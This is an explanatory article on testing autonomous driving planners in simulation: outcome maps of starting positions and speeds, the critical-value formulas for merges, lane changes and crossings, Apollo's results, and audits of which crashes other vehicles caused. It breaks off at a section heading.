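# Mapping where an autonomous driving planner is safe, unsafe or stalled across starting positions and speeds

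## What an outcome map shows and where the method came from

An autonomous driving system is software that drives a vehicle without continuous human control. Engineers test it mainly in simulation, because the situations that matter most for safety are rare on public roads and dangerous to stage there. An outcome map is one way to organise these tests. The tester runs a single traffic situation, such as joining a main road, many times, changing how far away the other vehicles are at the start. The tester then labels each run by whether the car waited safely, went safely, went unsafely, crashed or got stuck. A grid of these labels shows which starting positions the software can handle and which cause it to fail.

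*Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method, and the same four computer scientists extended it in two papers in 2025. They call the whole driving program the autopilot and the vehicle it drives during the test the ego vehicle. The planner is the part of the autopilot that sets the vehicle's path and speed using information about its surroundings.

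### One merge, run many times

In one example, an ego vehicle is standing at a yield sign where a side road joins a main road with a limit of 80 km/h. Another car, the arriving vehicle, is coming along the main road and has priority. Some way past the junction, a front vehicle is stopped in the lane the ego vehicle is about to join. The ego vehicle can let the arriving vehicle pass or pull out ahead of it. Pulling out first is safe only if there is enough time before the arriving vehicle reaches the junction and enough room to stop behind the front vehicle.

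The critical zone is the stretch of road where the ego and arriving vehicles could collide, and cd is its length along the ego vehicle's route. At an intersection, the zone is about 20 metres long. For a merge, Li and colleagues treat it as a point, so cd is zero. A starting condition consists of four numbers: the ego vehicle's distance to the critical zone (x_e), its speed (v_e), the arriving vehicle's distance to the zone (x_a) and the front vehicle's distance beyond it (x_f). Our car at the yield sign has x_e and v_e at zero, so the map's two axes are x_a and x_f.

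The table shows part of the map that Li and colleagues obtained for this merge using Apollo, an open-source autopilot from the Chinese company Baidu.

| x_a (rows), x_f (columns) | 0 m | 20 m | 40 m | 80 m | 120 m | 320 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | not run | waited | waited | waited | waited | waited |
| 80 m | waited | waited | waited | waited | waited | waited |
| 90 m | waited | went safely | waited | waited | crashed | crashed |
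| 95 m | waited | went safely | went safely | went safely | went safely | went safely |
| 160 m | waited | went safely | went safely | went safely | went safely | went safely |

In the column for 120 m, Apollo waits when the arriving vehicle starts 80 m away, hits it when it starts 90 m away, and pulls out safely from 95 m. In the column for 0 m, Apollo always waits because the front vehicle stands at the merging point. The testers skipped the cell marked "not run" because the arriving vehicle could not have braked in time behind the front vehicle. The full map has 14 rows and 17 columns, and all eight crashes are in the row for 90 m, so a tester who tried only 80 m and 100 m would have missed them.

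The situation gets easier along both axes, because a larger x_a gives the ego vehicle more time and a larger x_f gives it more room to brake. A consistent autopilot should therefore wait wherever either distance is short and go wherever both are long, with one boundary between the two regions. That boundary should lie roughly at the critical values, which are the smallest x_a and x_f at which safe progress is calculated to be possible.

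Each map holds for one ego speed. That speed also fixes the distance x_e, because Li and colleagues start the ego vehicle exactly one braking distance from the critical zone, where it can still just stop. For Apollo at 15 m/s, that distance is 31.7 m. For the merge, they drew four maps per autopilot, at 0, 5, 10 and 15 m/s. The predicted boundary changes with speed because a faster car starts further back, so it takes longer to reach the merging point, and it needs more room to stop after it arrives. As the ego speed increases from 0 to 15 m/s, Apollo's critical x_a rises from 59.5 m to 103.3 m and its critical x_f from 0 to 40.1 m.

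The speeds of the other two vehicles are not axes either. The calculation assumes the worst case, in which the arriving vehicle travels at the speed limit and the front vehicle is stationary. In the 2024 simulations, though, an autopilot also drove the arriving vehicle and sometimes slowed down for the ego vehicle, so some runs were easier than the calculation assumed.

### The four traffic situations

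Merging is one of four situations in which the method compares autopilots. In each, the ego vehicle goes through up to two phases. In the caution phase it approaches the critical zone, slows down if necessary and waits. In the progress phase it enters the zone, ahead of the arriving vehicle if there is one. Li and colleagues used these settings in 2024:

- Merging at a yield sign, as above, with a limit of 80 km/h on the main road.
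- Changing lanes on a straight two-lane road with the same limit. The ego vehicle has a vehicle ahead of it and moves to the outside lane over a distance of 13.5 m, without accelerating. The arriving vehicle comes up from behind in that lane, and the front vehicle is further along it.
- Crossing a main road at a yield sign. The critical zone covers 24 m of the ego vehicle's route, and the ego vehicle must clear all of it before the arriving vehicle gets there.
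- Crossing at traffic lights, again with a 24 m zone. The light turns from green to yellow just as the run begins. Yellow lasts 3 seconds, and then all directions have red for 2 seconds. The ego vehicle must either stop, or enter before its light turns red and leave before the cross traffic gets green. Arriving vehicles play no part here, so only x_f varies and the map shrinks to a single row for each speed.

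To justify using only these four scenarios and so few vehicles, Li and colleagues argue that any road network consists of a limited number of patterns, that a driver can act only on what is visible, and that each vehicle is responsible only for the space its right of way gives it. If so, the ego vehicle's choice depends on the nearest vehicle ahead and the nearest one arriving across its route, and other traffic should make no difference. They treat overtaking as two merges, one out of the lane and one back into it. They leave out following another car, which they consider easier and partly covered already.

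This argument is about how a sensible autopilot should behave, and a given autopilot may behave differently. The list is also incomplete. Its makers left four-way intersections and roundabouts for later, and none of the four situations includes a pedestrian or a cyclist.

### From a described situation to a fixed test

The idea of turning a traffic situation into a set of numbered tests is older than outcome maps. In *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018), Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer of the Technical University of Braunschweig proposed describing scenarios at three levels of detail, because no single description serves every purpose in car development. Safety experts discuss hazards in ordinary language, developers need measurable quantities with ranges, and a test needs exact values to be repeatable.

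A functional scenario describes a situation in words, for example a car following a truck through a curve in the right lane of a two-lane motorway. A logical scenario replaces the words with variables and gives each variable a range, sometimes with a probability distribution. A concrete scenario has one value for each variable.

The German research project PEGASUS worked with the same three levels, as *Open Problems in Engineering and Quality Assurance* (2018) describes. According to Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, the project aimed to close gaps in the testing of cars that let the driver do something else until the system asks for help, with motorway driving as the example. It ended in June 2019. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) presents the project as a response to how impractical it is to prove safety by distance driven. PEGASUS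 often appears alongside the three terms, but Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2025), in *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving*, credit Menzel and colleagues with introducing them and count PEGASUS among the projects that refined the approach for wider use.

In words, the merge scenario is a car joining a main road at a yield sign while another car approaches and a third stands further on. As a logical scenario, x_a and x_f each range from 0 to 320 m and v_e from 0 to 15 m/s. One concrete scenario within those ranges has v_e at 0, x_a at 90 m and x_f at 120 m, one of the cells where Apollo crashed. Neurohr and colleagues define a logical scenario mathematically as a function that assigns a concrete scenario to each point of a parameter space. ASAM's *Scenario abstraction*, part of an industry standard for describing scenarios, uses the term "scenario space" for the free dimensions.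 An outcome map shows a slice through that space at one ego speed, with a cell for each point someone has tried.

Neurohr and colleagues also point out that the original definition is ambiguous about whether a concrete scenario fixes only the start or the whole course of events. Each cell of an outcome map fixes only the start. What happens next depends on the autopilot, and the same cell can produce more than one outcome if the autopilot or the simulator behaves differently between runs.

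Testing now means searching a large space of possible runs. At steps of 1 m, x_a and x_f alone give 321 × 321 combinations, or about 103,000 runs for one autopilot at one speed in one situation. The tester cannot tell from the ranges which of these runs matter. Menzel and colleagues had already noted that an existing proposal for picking test values, such as those at the edges of a range, gave no way to determine meaningful coverage. Li and colleagues calculated the point where the autopilot should switch from waiting to going, and placed the tests around it. They used coarse steps elsewhere, and covered four autopilots in all four situations with 14,506 test cases.

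### What the autopilot gets to know

Autopilots come in two main designs, and the difference affects what a map can show. *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes modular systems, which have separate parts for perception, planning and control, from end-to-end systems, in which one deep-learning model turns sensor data directly into driving actions. In a modular autopilot, perception uses camera and laser data to locate other vehicles, planning chooses a path and speed, and control turns that choice into steering, acceleration and braking.

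A tester can intervene between these parts. For Apollo and Autoware, another open modular autopilot, Li and colleagues wrote a bridge program that passes the true state of the simulated world from the Carla simulator to the autopilot. This bypasses perception, so perception errors can't affect the result. If the car still pulls out in front of the arriving vehicle, the fault lies in the planner or in the control software that carries out its choice, though the control software is discussed less often.

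An end-to-end autopilot has no separate planner that can be given a list of vehicles, so Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) supplied simulated sensor data in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots*. All four systems received camera images, and three also received scans from LiDAR, a laser range sensor. A crash on one of these maps can come from failing to detect the arriving vehicle or from misjudging the gap, and the map does not show which. The simulator could produce different sensor data from the same state of the world, so the team ran every cell five times.

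Of the four end-to-end planners, only MILE has a neural network that produces the driving commands directly. In the other three, networks produce a trajectory, which a conventional controller then follows. InterFuser, one of these three, also has a separate safety module that adjusts the speed.

Comparisons between the two designs need care because the maps for Apollo and Autoware describe planning with perfect information, which no car has on a real road, while the end-to-end maps include perception errors.

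### Three papers and one target

In the 2024 paper, Changwen Li, Joseph Sifakis, Rongjie Yan and Jian Zhang tested Apollo, Autoware and the autopilots built into two simulators, Carla and LGSVL. Its theoretical companion, *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), by Marius Bozga and Sifakis, is about building autopilots. In their design, a car drives cautiously until a clearance condition holds, and only then switches to progress. They also warn that an extremely cautious autopilot may be safe and still use the road badly, possibly to the point of deadlock. The maps reflect that concern by recording overcaution, which is waiting although safe progress is possible, and blocking, which is stopping partway through a manoeuvre in another vehicle's path.

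In January 2025 the four named the method CCTest, for critical configuration testing, and applied it to the end-to-end autopilots InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive. These autopilots had top speeds of only 4.0 to 6.5 m/s, so their maps cover just two starting speeds, 0 and 4 m/s. By July the focus had shifted from finding defects to establishing what a passed test shows. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) used the results for all eight autopilots to ask whether an autopilot that succeeds in a hard case also succeeds in easier ones, which they call rationality, and whether one restarted partway through a manoeuvre would continue as before, which they call determinacy.

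All three papers focus on the moment when the car changes from caution to progress. The July paper gives the fullest reason, which is that a car can pass many tests by luck. Suppose the ego vehicle and the arriving vehicle approach a merge at the same constant speed, and a collision means that both are within 5 m of the merging point at once. If their distances to that point differ by more than 10 m, they cannot collide even if the ego vehicle pays no attention, so passing is no evidence that it drives safely. Li and colleagues therefore want tests in which the ego vehicle has to change its speed to avoid breaking a safety rule or, when overtaking, to avoid losing time.

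They also want the ego vehicle to be the one without priority. The other vehicles then only have to obey the traffic rules, and the tester can set their movements in advance without predicting what the ego vehicle will do. This choice also makes blame easier to assign. If the ego vehicle had the right of way and another vehicle cut across it, we would learn little about the ego vehicle's planner from a crash.

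Choosing between waiting at a yield sign and pulling out is harder than waiting or pulling out onto an empty road. The planner has to estimate how long the car will take to reach the critical zone, how fast it will be going when it gets there and how much room it will then need to stop. Li and colleagues called the change between waiting and going the "Achilles heel" of the first four autopilots they tested, and added that random simulation would have trouble finding it. Apollo's results when merging from rest support this. Its crashes lie somewhere between the rows for 85 m and 95 m, so a tester who placed the arriving vehicle at random within 320 m would hit that band at most about 3% of the time.

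## Computing which starting conditions allow safe progress

A crash counts against an autopilot only if the autopilot could have avoided it. Suppose a tester starts Apollo at 20 m/s in a single lane with a parked truck 30 m ahead. Apollo needs 50 m to stop from that speed, so it hits the truck whatever its planner decides, and the tester learns nothing about the planner. Li and colleagues call this kind of failure a false rejection and argue that many test methods produce it. One tool, AV-Fuzzer, steers the surrounding vehicles to create dangerous situations for the car under test. Li and colleagues cite a manual analysis in which the other vehicles were to blame for 151 of the 192 accidents AV-Fuzzer produced.

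Research in this area usually aims to make tests harder. Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026), in *From Research to Practice*, reviewed 16 studies on how to test end-to-end systems, and all 16 mainly generate critical (unusually challenging) scenarios. One of them is CCTest, the method behind outcome maps, which also limits difficulty by requiring that at least one safe response exist, given how quickly the vehicle can brake and accelerate. Some other researchers judge whether a crash was avoidable by comparing the car with a model of a competent driver, while Li and colleagues calculate it from the car's own abilities.

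Each run begins one braking distance from the critical zone, so the ego vehicle can always stop in time and every cell of an outcome map is a fair test. The next step is to determine in which cells the vehicle could also proceed safely.

### The hardest version of each test

The four numbers in a starting condition do not fully determine a test, because the arriving and front vehicles could speed up or slow down in countless ways after the start. To avoid testing them all, Li and colleagues rank tests by difficulty. The July 2025 paper defines a policy as the ego vehicle's complete sequence of positions and speeds, and counts one test as at least as hard as another if every policy that is safe in the first is also safe in the second.

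In two tests, A and B, the ego vehicle has the same start. At every moment in A, the arriving vehicle is at least as close to the critical zone as in B and at least as fast, while the front vehicle is at least as close and no faster. If the ego vehicle can go first in A and still stop behind the front vehicle, the same drive also works in B, because it has at least as much time and room there.

An arriving vehicle that obeys the law can go no faster than the speed limit, vl, and the front vehicle can go no slower than zero. So for any given starting distances, the hardest case is the arriving vehicle travelling at a constant vl with the front vehicle at rest. If going first is safe in that case, it is safe however else the two vehicles behave within the rules.

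Li and colleagues state this result for all policies, but it does not hold for some. A vehicle following a plan to enter the zone six seconds after the start, once a fast arriving vehicle has passed, could hit a slower one that gets there at that moment. This does not affect the critical values, which concern only cases where the planner's vehicle goes first. The January 2025 definition also avoids the problem, because it requires only that if a safe policy exists in the harder test, then a safe policy, possibly a different one, exists in the easier test.

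### Braking distance, acceleration time and speed reached

With the other two vehicles fixed in this way, the answer depends on the ego vehicle's ability to stop and to get away. Li and colleagues describe this with three functions:

- B(v) is the distance the vehicle needs to brake from speed v to a standstill.
- AT(v, x) is the time it needs to cover distance x when it accelerates from speed v.
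- AV(v, x) is the speed it has reached at the end of that distance.

The braking function comes from an earlier theoretical paper, *Correct by Design Coordination of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022), in which a central program gives each vehicle a stretch of free road that crosses no other vehicle's. A vehicle stays safe by choosing a speed that always lets it brake within its own stretch. The caution rule in the outcome maps applies the same idea, with the free road ending at the critical zone.

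These are some of the values Li and colleagues obtained for Apollo.

| Starting speed v | B(v) | AT and AV over 10 m | AT and AV over 20 m | AT and AV over 40 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 0 m | 3.7 s, 5.8 m/s | 5.0 s, 8.4 m/s | 6.8 s, 12.1 m/s |
| 5 m/s | 6.1 m | 1.7 s, 6.9 m/s | 2.9 s, 9.2 m/s | 4.6 s, 12.7 m/s |
| 10 m/s | 17.3 m | 1.0 s, 10.6 m/s | 1.8 s, 12.1 m/s | 3.2 s, 15.0 m/s |
| 15 m/s | 31.7 m | 0.7 s, 15.3 m/s | 1.3 s, 16.1 m/s | 2.4 s, 18.3 m/s |

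Apollo, Autoware and LGSVL publish limits from which a tester can calculate the functions. Apollo accelerates at no more than 2 m/s² and brakes at no more than 6 m/s². It also limits jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, to between −4 and 2 m/s³, so the car can build up acceleration or ease off braking at up to 2 m/s³, and build up braking or ease off acceleration at up to 4 m/s³.

Braking from 15 m/s then has three stages. Apollo takes 1.5 s to build up to full braking, which covers 20.3 m and brings the speed down to 10.5 m/s. It holds full braking for a quarter of a second, covering another 2.4 m. Finally, it eases off the brakes over 3 s and stops after another 9 m. The total is the 31.7 m in the table. A car that braked at 6 m/s² throughout would need only 18.8 m, so the jerk limit adds 12.9 m to Apollo's braking distance.

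The acceleration functions work in the same way. If Apollo accelerates for T seconds and has time to reach its full 2 m/s², which requires T to be at least 1.5 s, its limits reduce to two formulas:

- Distance covered: x = v·T + (T − 0.5)²
- Speed reached: AV = v + 2T − 1.5

For example, from rest over 20 m, the first formula gives T = √20 + 0.5, or about 5.0 s, and the second gives 8.4 m/s. Both agree with the table.

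Carla's built-in autopilot has no published limits, so Li and colleagues measured them with trial runs. For B(v), they started the car at speed v with an obstacle ahead and moved the obstacle further away until the car first stopped without hitting it. For the other two functions, they put the car on a clear road with a speed limit above v. They recorded the time and distance the car took to reach that limit, then adjusted the limit until the distance equaled x.

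The procedure for the four end-to-end autopilots was simpler. The car drove the distance x on a clear road, and the time taken and final speed were recorded. InterFuser, Transfuser and LMDrive share one set of values because their controllers use the same acceleration and braking settings. From 4 m/s, these three stop in 1.9 m and MILE stops in 2.4 m.

The trial runs rely on the functions being monotonic, so that a car that stops safely for an obstacle at one distance also does so for one further away. The test for B(v) ends at the first safe stop, which would otherwise be too early. A further complication is that the braking rate in Apollo, Autoware and Carla depends partly on how long the car has already been braking.

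The three functions describe the car as its autopilot drives it, and autopilots differ widely. Carla's autopilot stops from 15 m/s in 15.8 m, half the distance Apollo needs. Autoware accelerates at no more than 1 m/s² and takes 5.0 s to cover its first 10 m from rest, while Apollo takes 3.7 s. An autopilot that brakes or accelerates gently therefore gets easier tests, because the calculation doesn't require anything its own settings rule out, even if the car could brake harder. Li and colleagues raise a version of this problem in their July 2025 paper, warning that unrealistic acceleration rates can lead to wrong conclusions about how well an autopilot copes.

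### Conditions for a merge

The condition for caution is the simplest. The ego vehicle must be able to stop before the critical zone, so B(v_e) ≤ x_e. The two sides are equal at the testers' starting positions.

For progress, Li and colleagues assume that the ego vehicle accelerates as hard as its autopilot allows and reaches the merging point after AT(v_e, x_e) seconds. Meanwhile the arriving vehicle covers vl·AT(v_e, x_e) metres. It then has the ego vehicle ahead of it in the same lane and needs its full braking distance, B(vl), to be sure of stopping in time. The starting distance must cover both parts:

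x_a ≥ B(vl) + vl·AT(v_e, x_e)

The second condition concerns the front vehicle. The ego vehicle reaches the merging point at speed AV(v_e, x_e) and must be able to stop from there:

x_f ≥ B(AV(v_e, x_e))

The critical values x̂_a and x̂_f are the distances at which these conditions hold exactly, with nothing to spare.

For example, an ego vehicle driven by Apollo starts 31.7 m from the merging point at 15 m/s. It reaches the merging point in 1.97 s, travelling at 17.4 m/s, and then needs 40.1 m to stop, which is the critical x_f. The arriving vehicle, also driven by Apollo, travels at the speed limit of 80 km/h (22.2 m/s). It covers 43.8 m in those 1.97 s and needs another 59.5 m to stop under Apollo's braking limits, so the critical x_a is 103.3 m.

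The same steps give the values for the other speeds.

| Ego speed v_e | Distance x_e | Time to merging point | Arriving vehicle travels | Critical x_a | Speed at merging point | Critical x_f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 0 m | 0 s | 0 m | 59.5 m | 0 m/s | 0 m |
| 5 m/s | 6.1 m | 1.1 s | 24.6 m | 84.1 m | 5.8 m/s | 7.6 m |
| 10 m/s | 17.3 m | 1.6 s | 35.6 m | 95.1 m | 11.7 m/s | 21.8 m |
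| 15 m/s | 31.7 m | 2.0 s | 43.8 m | 103.3 m | 17.4 m/s | 40.1 m |

The arriving vehicle's braking distance makes up more than half of the critical x_a in every row. Based on this distance, the testers skipped the cells of the merge and lane-change maps where x_a and x_f add up to less than 59.5 m.

In the first row, the stationary ego vehicle is already at the merging point, so the formula gives it no travel time and counts it as merged when the run begins. The arriving vehicle then only needs room to stop behind it. A critical x_f of 0 m also arises because the calculation treats each car as a point. A real car could not join the lane if another car were standing exactly at the merging point.

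The condition is also lenient toward the ego vehicle. It counts a merge as safe even if the arriving vehicle, which has priority, has to brake from 80 km/h to a standstill. Most drivers would not call that giving way. The condition is reasonable as a minimum standard for avoiding a collision, and its leniency strengthens the case against an autopilot that crashes at distances well above the minimum. In Apollo's crashes from rest, the arriving vehicle started 90 m away, about 30 m more than the calculation requires.

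### Lane changes and crossings

In a lane change, the caution condition applies to the distance to the vehicle ahead in the car's own lane. The ego vehicle keeps its speed while it moves across, which takes x_e/v_e seconds, so Li and colleagues give these conditions for progress:

- x_a ≥ B(vl) + vl·x_e/v_e
- x_f ≥ B(v_e)

The lane change covers a fixed 13.5 m, so a faster car finishes it sooner. At 5 m/s it takes 2.7 s, during which the arriving vehicle travels 60 m. At 20 m/s it takes 0.7 s, and the arriving vehicle travels only 15 m. Higher speed therefore lowers the critical x_a, the opposite of what happens in a merge.

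At a crossing with a yield sign, the ego vehicle has to cover x_e + cd, the distance to the zone plus the zone's length, before the arriving vehicle gets there:

- x_a ≥ vl·AT(v_e, x_e + cd)
- x_f ≥ B(AV(v_e, x_e + cd))

The condition does not include the braking distance B(vl), because the ego vehicle has left the arriving vehicle's path by the time that vehicle arrives. The condition has no safety margin, since at the critical value one vehicle enters the zone just as the other leaves.

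Apollo needs 5.4 s to clear the 24 m zone from rest, and the arriving vehicle covers 120 m in that time. At 15 m/s, Apollo has 55.7 m to travel but needs only 3.2 s, which lowers the critical x_a to 71.5 m. However, Apollo then leaves much faster and needs far more room beyond the zone.

| Ego speed v_e | Lane change: critical x_a | Lane change: critical x_f | Yield-sign crossing: critical x_a | Yield-sign crossing: critical x_f |
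|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | not tested | not tested | 120.0 m | 15.4 m |
| 5 m/s | 119.6 m | 6.1 m | 84.8 m | 20.2 m |
| 10 m/s | 89.6 m | 17.2 m | 73.9 m | 32.2 m |
| 15 m/s | 79.5 m | 31.7 m | 71.5 m | 49.8 m |
| 20 m/s | 74.5 m | 50.0 m | not tested | not tested |

Each of these calculations covers one manoeuvre, but a journey is a long series of them. *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems* proves that a vehicle that drives safely in each type of situation also drives safely over a whole journey, provided certain timing conditions hold. The proof covers driving policies that follow the rules above, not autopilots that have only passed some tests in each situation.

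### Why Apollo cannot start safely at its traffic light

At traffic lights, the timing of the signal replaces the arriving vehicle in the calculation. With 3 s of yellow and then 2 s of red in all directions, the ego vehicle must meet three conditions to go safely:

- It enters the zone before its own light turns red, so AT(v_e, x_e) ≤ 3 s.
- It leaves the zone before the cross traffic gets green, so AT(v_e, x_e + cd) ≤ 5 s.
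- It can stop behind the front vehicle, so x_f ≥ B(AV(v_e, x_e + cd)).

A car standing at the edge of the zone meets the first condition at once. To meet the second, it must cover 24 m from rest within 5 s. Apollo's formula gives T = √24 + 0.5 ≈ 5.4 s, which is 0.4 s too long however much free road lies beyond the junction, so the only safe response is to wait. Li and colleagues found that Apollo set off anyway at every value of x_f they tried, and was still in the zone when the cross traffic got a green light.

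The result is sensitive to the length of the zone. Apollo can cover 20.25 m in 5 s from rest, so it could just clear a 20 m zone, the length Li and colleagues used for the end-to-end autopilots a year later.

A car that is already moving has enough time to enter and clear the zone, so only the front vehicle matters. Apollo enters the zone after 1.1 s and clears it after 3.8 s when it starts at 5 m/s, and enters after 2.0 s and clears after 3.2 s when it starts at 15 m/s. For speeds from 5 to 15 m/s, the critical x_f is the same as at the yield-sign crossing because the car covers the same distance and leaves at the same speed. At 20 m/s, the critical x_f is 59.5 m, which is Apollo's braking distance from 80 km/h.

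### The map the theory predicts

The two critical values separate the cells where the ego vehicle should wait from those where it can go. At traffic lights, only x̂_f matters, as long as the two timing conditions hold.

The July 2025 paper adds another boundary further out, written x̃_a. Beyond it, the ego vehicle reaches the conflict point ahead of the arriving vehicle without changing its speed at all. These are the tests that a car can pass by luck, and Li and colleagues call them irrelevant. They place the boundary at vl·x_e/v_e. For a merge, it also needs the arriving vehicle's braking distance, which makes it B(vl) + vl·x_e/v_e. With that correction, the predicted map for a moving car looks like this:

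| Arriving vehicle's distance | x_f below x̂_f | x_f at or above x̂_f |
|---|---|---|
| x_a below x̂_a | wait | wait |
| x_a between x̂_a and x̃_a | wait | can go, but only by speeding up |
| x_a above x̃_a | wait | can go without speeding up |

For Apollo's merges, the middle row covers only a narrow range of x_a. From 15 m/s, the car reaches the merging point in 1.97 s if it accelerates fully and in 2.11 s if it keeps its speed. That difference corresponds to 3.2 m of x_a, so the middle row runs only from 103.3 m to 106.5 m. At 5 m/s, the range is about 2.5 m wide. The testers used steps of 5 m near the critical values, so only a row or two of each map falls within this range.

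Crossings are different because the car can also accelerate through the 24 m zone. At 5 m/s, Apollo takes 3.8 s to clear the zone at full acceleration and 6.0 s at constant speed, so the strip is about 49 m deep. When the car starts from rest, every test of pulling out is relevant in this sense, because the car must accelerate to move.

The outer part of a map, beyond x̃_a, is worth testing even though passes there prove little. A failure there still counts against an autopilot, and so does waiting for a vehicle hundreds of metres away.

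The calculated boundaries are estimates in any case, because Li and colleagues do not know the braking and acceleration functions exactly.

The values are also specific to one autopilot and one set of traffic speeds. For InterFuser's merges, the critical x_a is 2.3 m from rest and 4.2 m at 4 m/s. These figures apply to an arriving vehicle travelling at 5 m/s, InterFuser's top speed. The vehicle's braking distance from that speed is also 2.3 m, which matches the critical x_a from rest. Apollo's values are much larger mainly because its arriving traffic travels at 80 km/h, so comparing the two sets does not show which autopilot is better at merging.

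### When going is safe below the critical values

In 2024, Li and colleagues pointed out that an autopilot can sometimes proceed safely in the region where the map predicts waiting. The calculation assumes that the arriving vehicle holds its speed until the ego vehicle reaches the zone, and that the ego vehicle accelerates fully until it has cleared the zone.

A smaller x_a can be enough if the arriving vehicle slows down early. In Apollo's merges at 15 m/s, the critical value is 103.3 m, but the ego vehicle merged safely when the arriving vehicle started 65 m away, because the arriving vehicle stopped before the merging point and let it in.

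If the ego vehicle accelerates less, it reaches the merging point more slowly, and a smaller x_f can be enough. For example, Apollo at 10 m/s went safely with the front vehicle only 5 m beyond the merging point, whereas at full acceleration it would have needed 21.8 m.

Merging more slowly shortens the distance the ego vehicle needs to stop afterwards, but it takes longer, so the arriving vehicle must start further away. At a constant 15 m/s, Apollo needs 31.7 m to stop after merging, 8.4 m less than if it had accelerated, and the arriving vehicle must start 3.2 m further away. Each way of driving has its own pair of minimum distances, which define a safe rectangle on the map. Together, the rectangles form a region with a stepped edge, part of which lies below x̂_f.

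The July 2025 paper's claim that no safe progress is possible below the critical values is therefore too strict. Those values are exact only for a car that accelerates fully in front of an arriving vehicle that does not slow down. A crash with both distances above their critical values is good evidence of a defect, because the car had a safe way through. Getting through safely with one distance below its critical value is not in itself an error.

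### Two traps in the published formulas

The merge condition in the 2024 paper is the one to use for repeating these calculations. Li and colleagues (July 2025) treat merges and intersections together and give the critical x_a for both as vl·AT(v_e, x_e), without the braking term B(vl). For Apollo at 15 m/s, this gives 43.8 m instead of 103.3 m. At 43.8 m, the two vehicles reach the merging point at the same moment, with the arriving vehicle about 5 m/s faster. From rest, the formula gives 0 m, which would allow a stationary car to pull out while the arriving vehicle is passing. The January 2025 paper keeps the braking term for merges and adds cd to the distance travelled, which makes no difference when cd is zero.

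Some inequality signs are also reversed in print. The 2024 paper states that progress in a merge is possible when x_a and x_f are at or below their critical values, but the derivation just before it requires them to be at or above those values. The July 2025 paper gives the condition for stopping once as x_e ≤ B(v_e), which would start the car too close to stop. It also states that safe progress is impossible when x̂_f ≤ x_f, which would rule out going whenever the road ahead is clear. A quick check is to make x_a and x_f very large, as on an empty road. If the conditions then forbid going, a sign is reversed.

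## Other ways to decide whether a crash was avoidable

Li and colleagues calculate in advance whether the ego vehicle has a safe way through a test. Many automatic test generators skip this step, so someone has to work out afterwards who caused each crash.

### Crashes that other vehicles caused

The most lopsided count comes from *Doppelgänger Test Generation for Revealing Bugs in Autonomous Driving Software*, by Huai, Chen and colleagues. As a simple baseline for their tool, DoppelTest, they put one car driven by Apollo among vehicles that held a constant speed and ignored the traffic rules and everyone else. In 240 hours this produced 1,109 scenarios with collisions, none of which were Apollo's fault. In 1,097, another vehicle rear-ended Apollo's car while it was waiting at a stop line or cruising normally. In the other 12, a vehicle broke a traffic rule that Apollo assumed it would follow.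 In one of these, Apollo's car had stopped at its stop sign and moved off into an empty intersection when another vehicle drove past its own stop sign at 10 m/s, turned right without slowing down and hit it.

This baseline was deliberately crude. Huai and colleagues consider it about as capable as the published tools of the time, but they did not run those tools, which depended on a simulator no longer maintained.

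The AV-Fuzzer figure, 151 of 192, does describe a published tool. It comes from *DiaVio*, in which Lu, Tian and colleagues (2024) ran AV-Fuzzer against Apollo for 24 hours. Two of them independently judged every crash, and a third helped settle disagreements. Some of the 151 were clear cases, such as a car hitting Apollo from behind at a red light. In others, a vehicle crossed a solid line into Apollo's side or overtook and squeezed in just ahead.

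That study tested whether a language model could do the judging. Its verdicts matched those of the human judges on all but 13 of the AV-Fuzzer crashes, which it wrongly attributed to Apollo. In each, another vehicle had overtaken and almost finished changing lanes when Apollo hit it. The language model classed these as ordinary rear-end collisions, while the human judges blamed the lane change.

The share of crashes blamed on other vehicles can also vary between studies of the same tool. *DriveFuzz* (2022) reported 30 new bugs in Autoware and in the Behavior Agent, a driving program for the Carla simulator. Li and colleagues cite an audit that blamed other vehicles for 10 of the tool's 31 crashes, or about a third. In the *DiaVio* study, Lu and colleagues ran the tool themselves and blamed other vehicles for 10 of 19, or about half. Both crash counts are small.

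Training the other vehicles by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for creating danger, still produces some crashes that are not the ego vehicle's fault. Li and colleagues cite results in which these made up between 5.9% and 36.7% of crashes. They also put the share at 25 of 104 on the Carla Leaderboard, a public benchmark.

### Making the other vehicles behave

In DoppelTest, the autopilot under test drives every vehicle. If two vehicles collide, at least one must have made a mistake, so the crash reveals a defect. Huai and colleagues found 165 scenarios with violations this way, and 123 of them revealed defects in Apollo. Only pedestrians still followed a script, and in the other 42 scenarios a pedestrian walked into a slow-moving car that had the right of way.

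Identifying the vehicle at fault does not remove duplicate crashes, however. Li and colleagues report that 52 of 330 DoppelTest scenarios ended in accidents, but only four of the 52 were distinct tests. The rest differed only in objects that did not affect the ego vehicle's driving.

In *DynNPC* (Lu, Tian and colleagues, 2024), the other vehicles choose their movements during the run. They obey traffic lights and prefer manoeuvres that cross the ego vehicle's expected path. The share of violations caused by the ego vehicle was on average 72% higher than with five earlier tools. By default, a vehicle may change lanes in front of the ego vehicle only if it is at least 30 m ahead. This is a simple test of whether the ego vehicle has a fair chance of avoiding a crash, but it does not account for speed. From 30 m, an ego vehicle travelling 5 m/s faster than the other car would reach it in 6 s,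 while one travelling 20 m/s faster would reach it in 1.5 s.

If a change to the planner removes a crash, the planner could have avoided it. Kim, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SafePlanner*, found 520 hazardous behaviours in 20,635 tests of Apollo, including crashes, cars that stopped moving and cars that failed to reach their destination. They traced these by hand to 15 root causes and patched four, after which the problems from those four disappeared. A successful repair is strong evidence, but someone has to understand and fix the fault first, so this method can't help decide which tests to run.

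The audits also assess fault, which is slightly different from whether the autopilot could have avoided the crash. A driver who cuts in too closely is at fault even if the car behind had plenty of time to brake, so a crash can be the other driver's fault and still reveal a defect in the autopilot. Regulators deal with this by calculating what a good human driver could have done.

### A competent and careful driver

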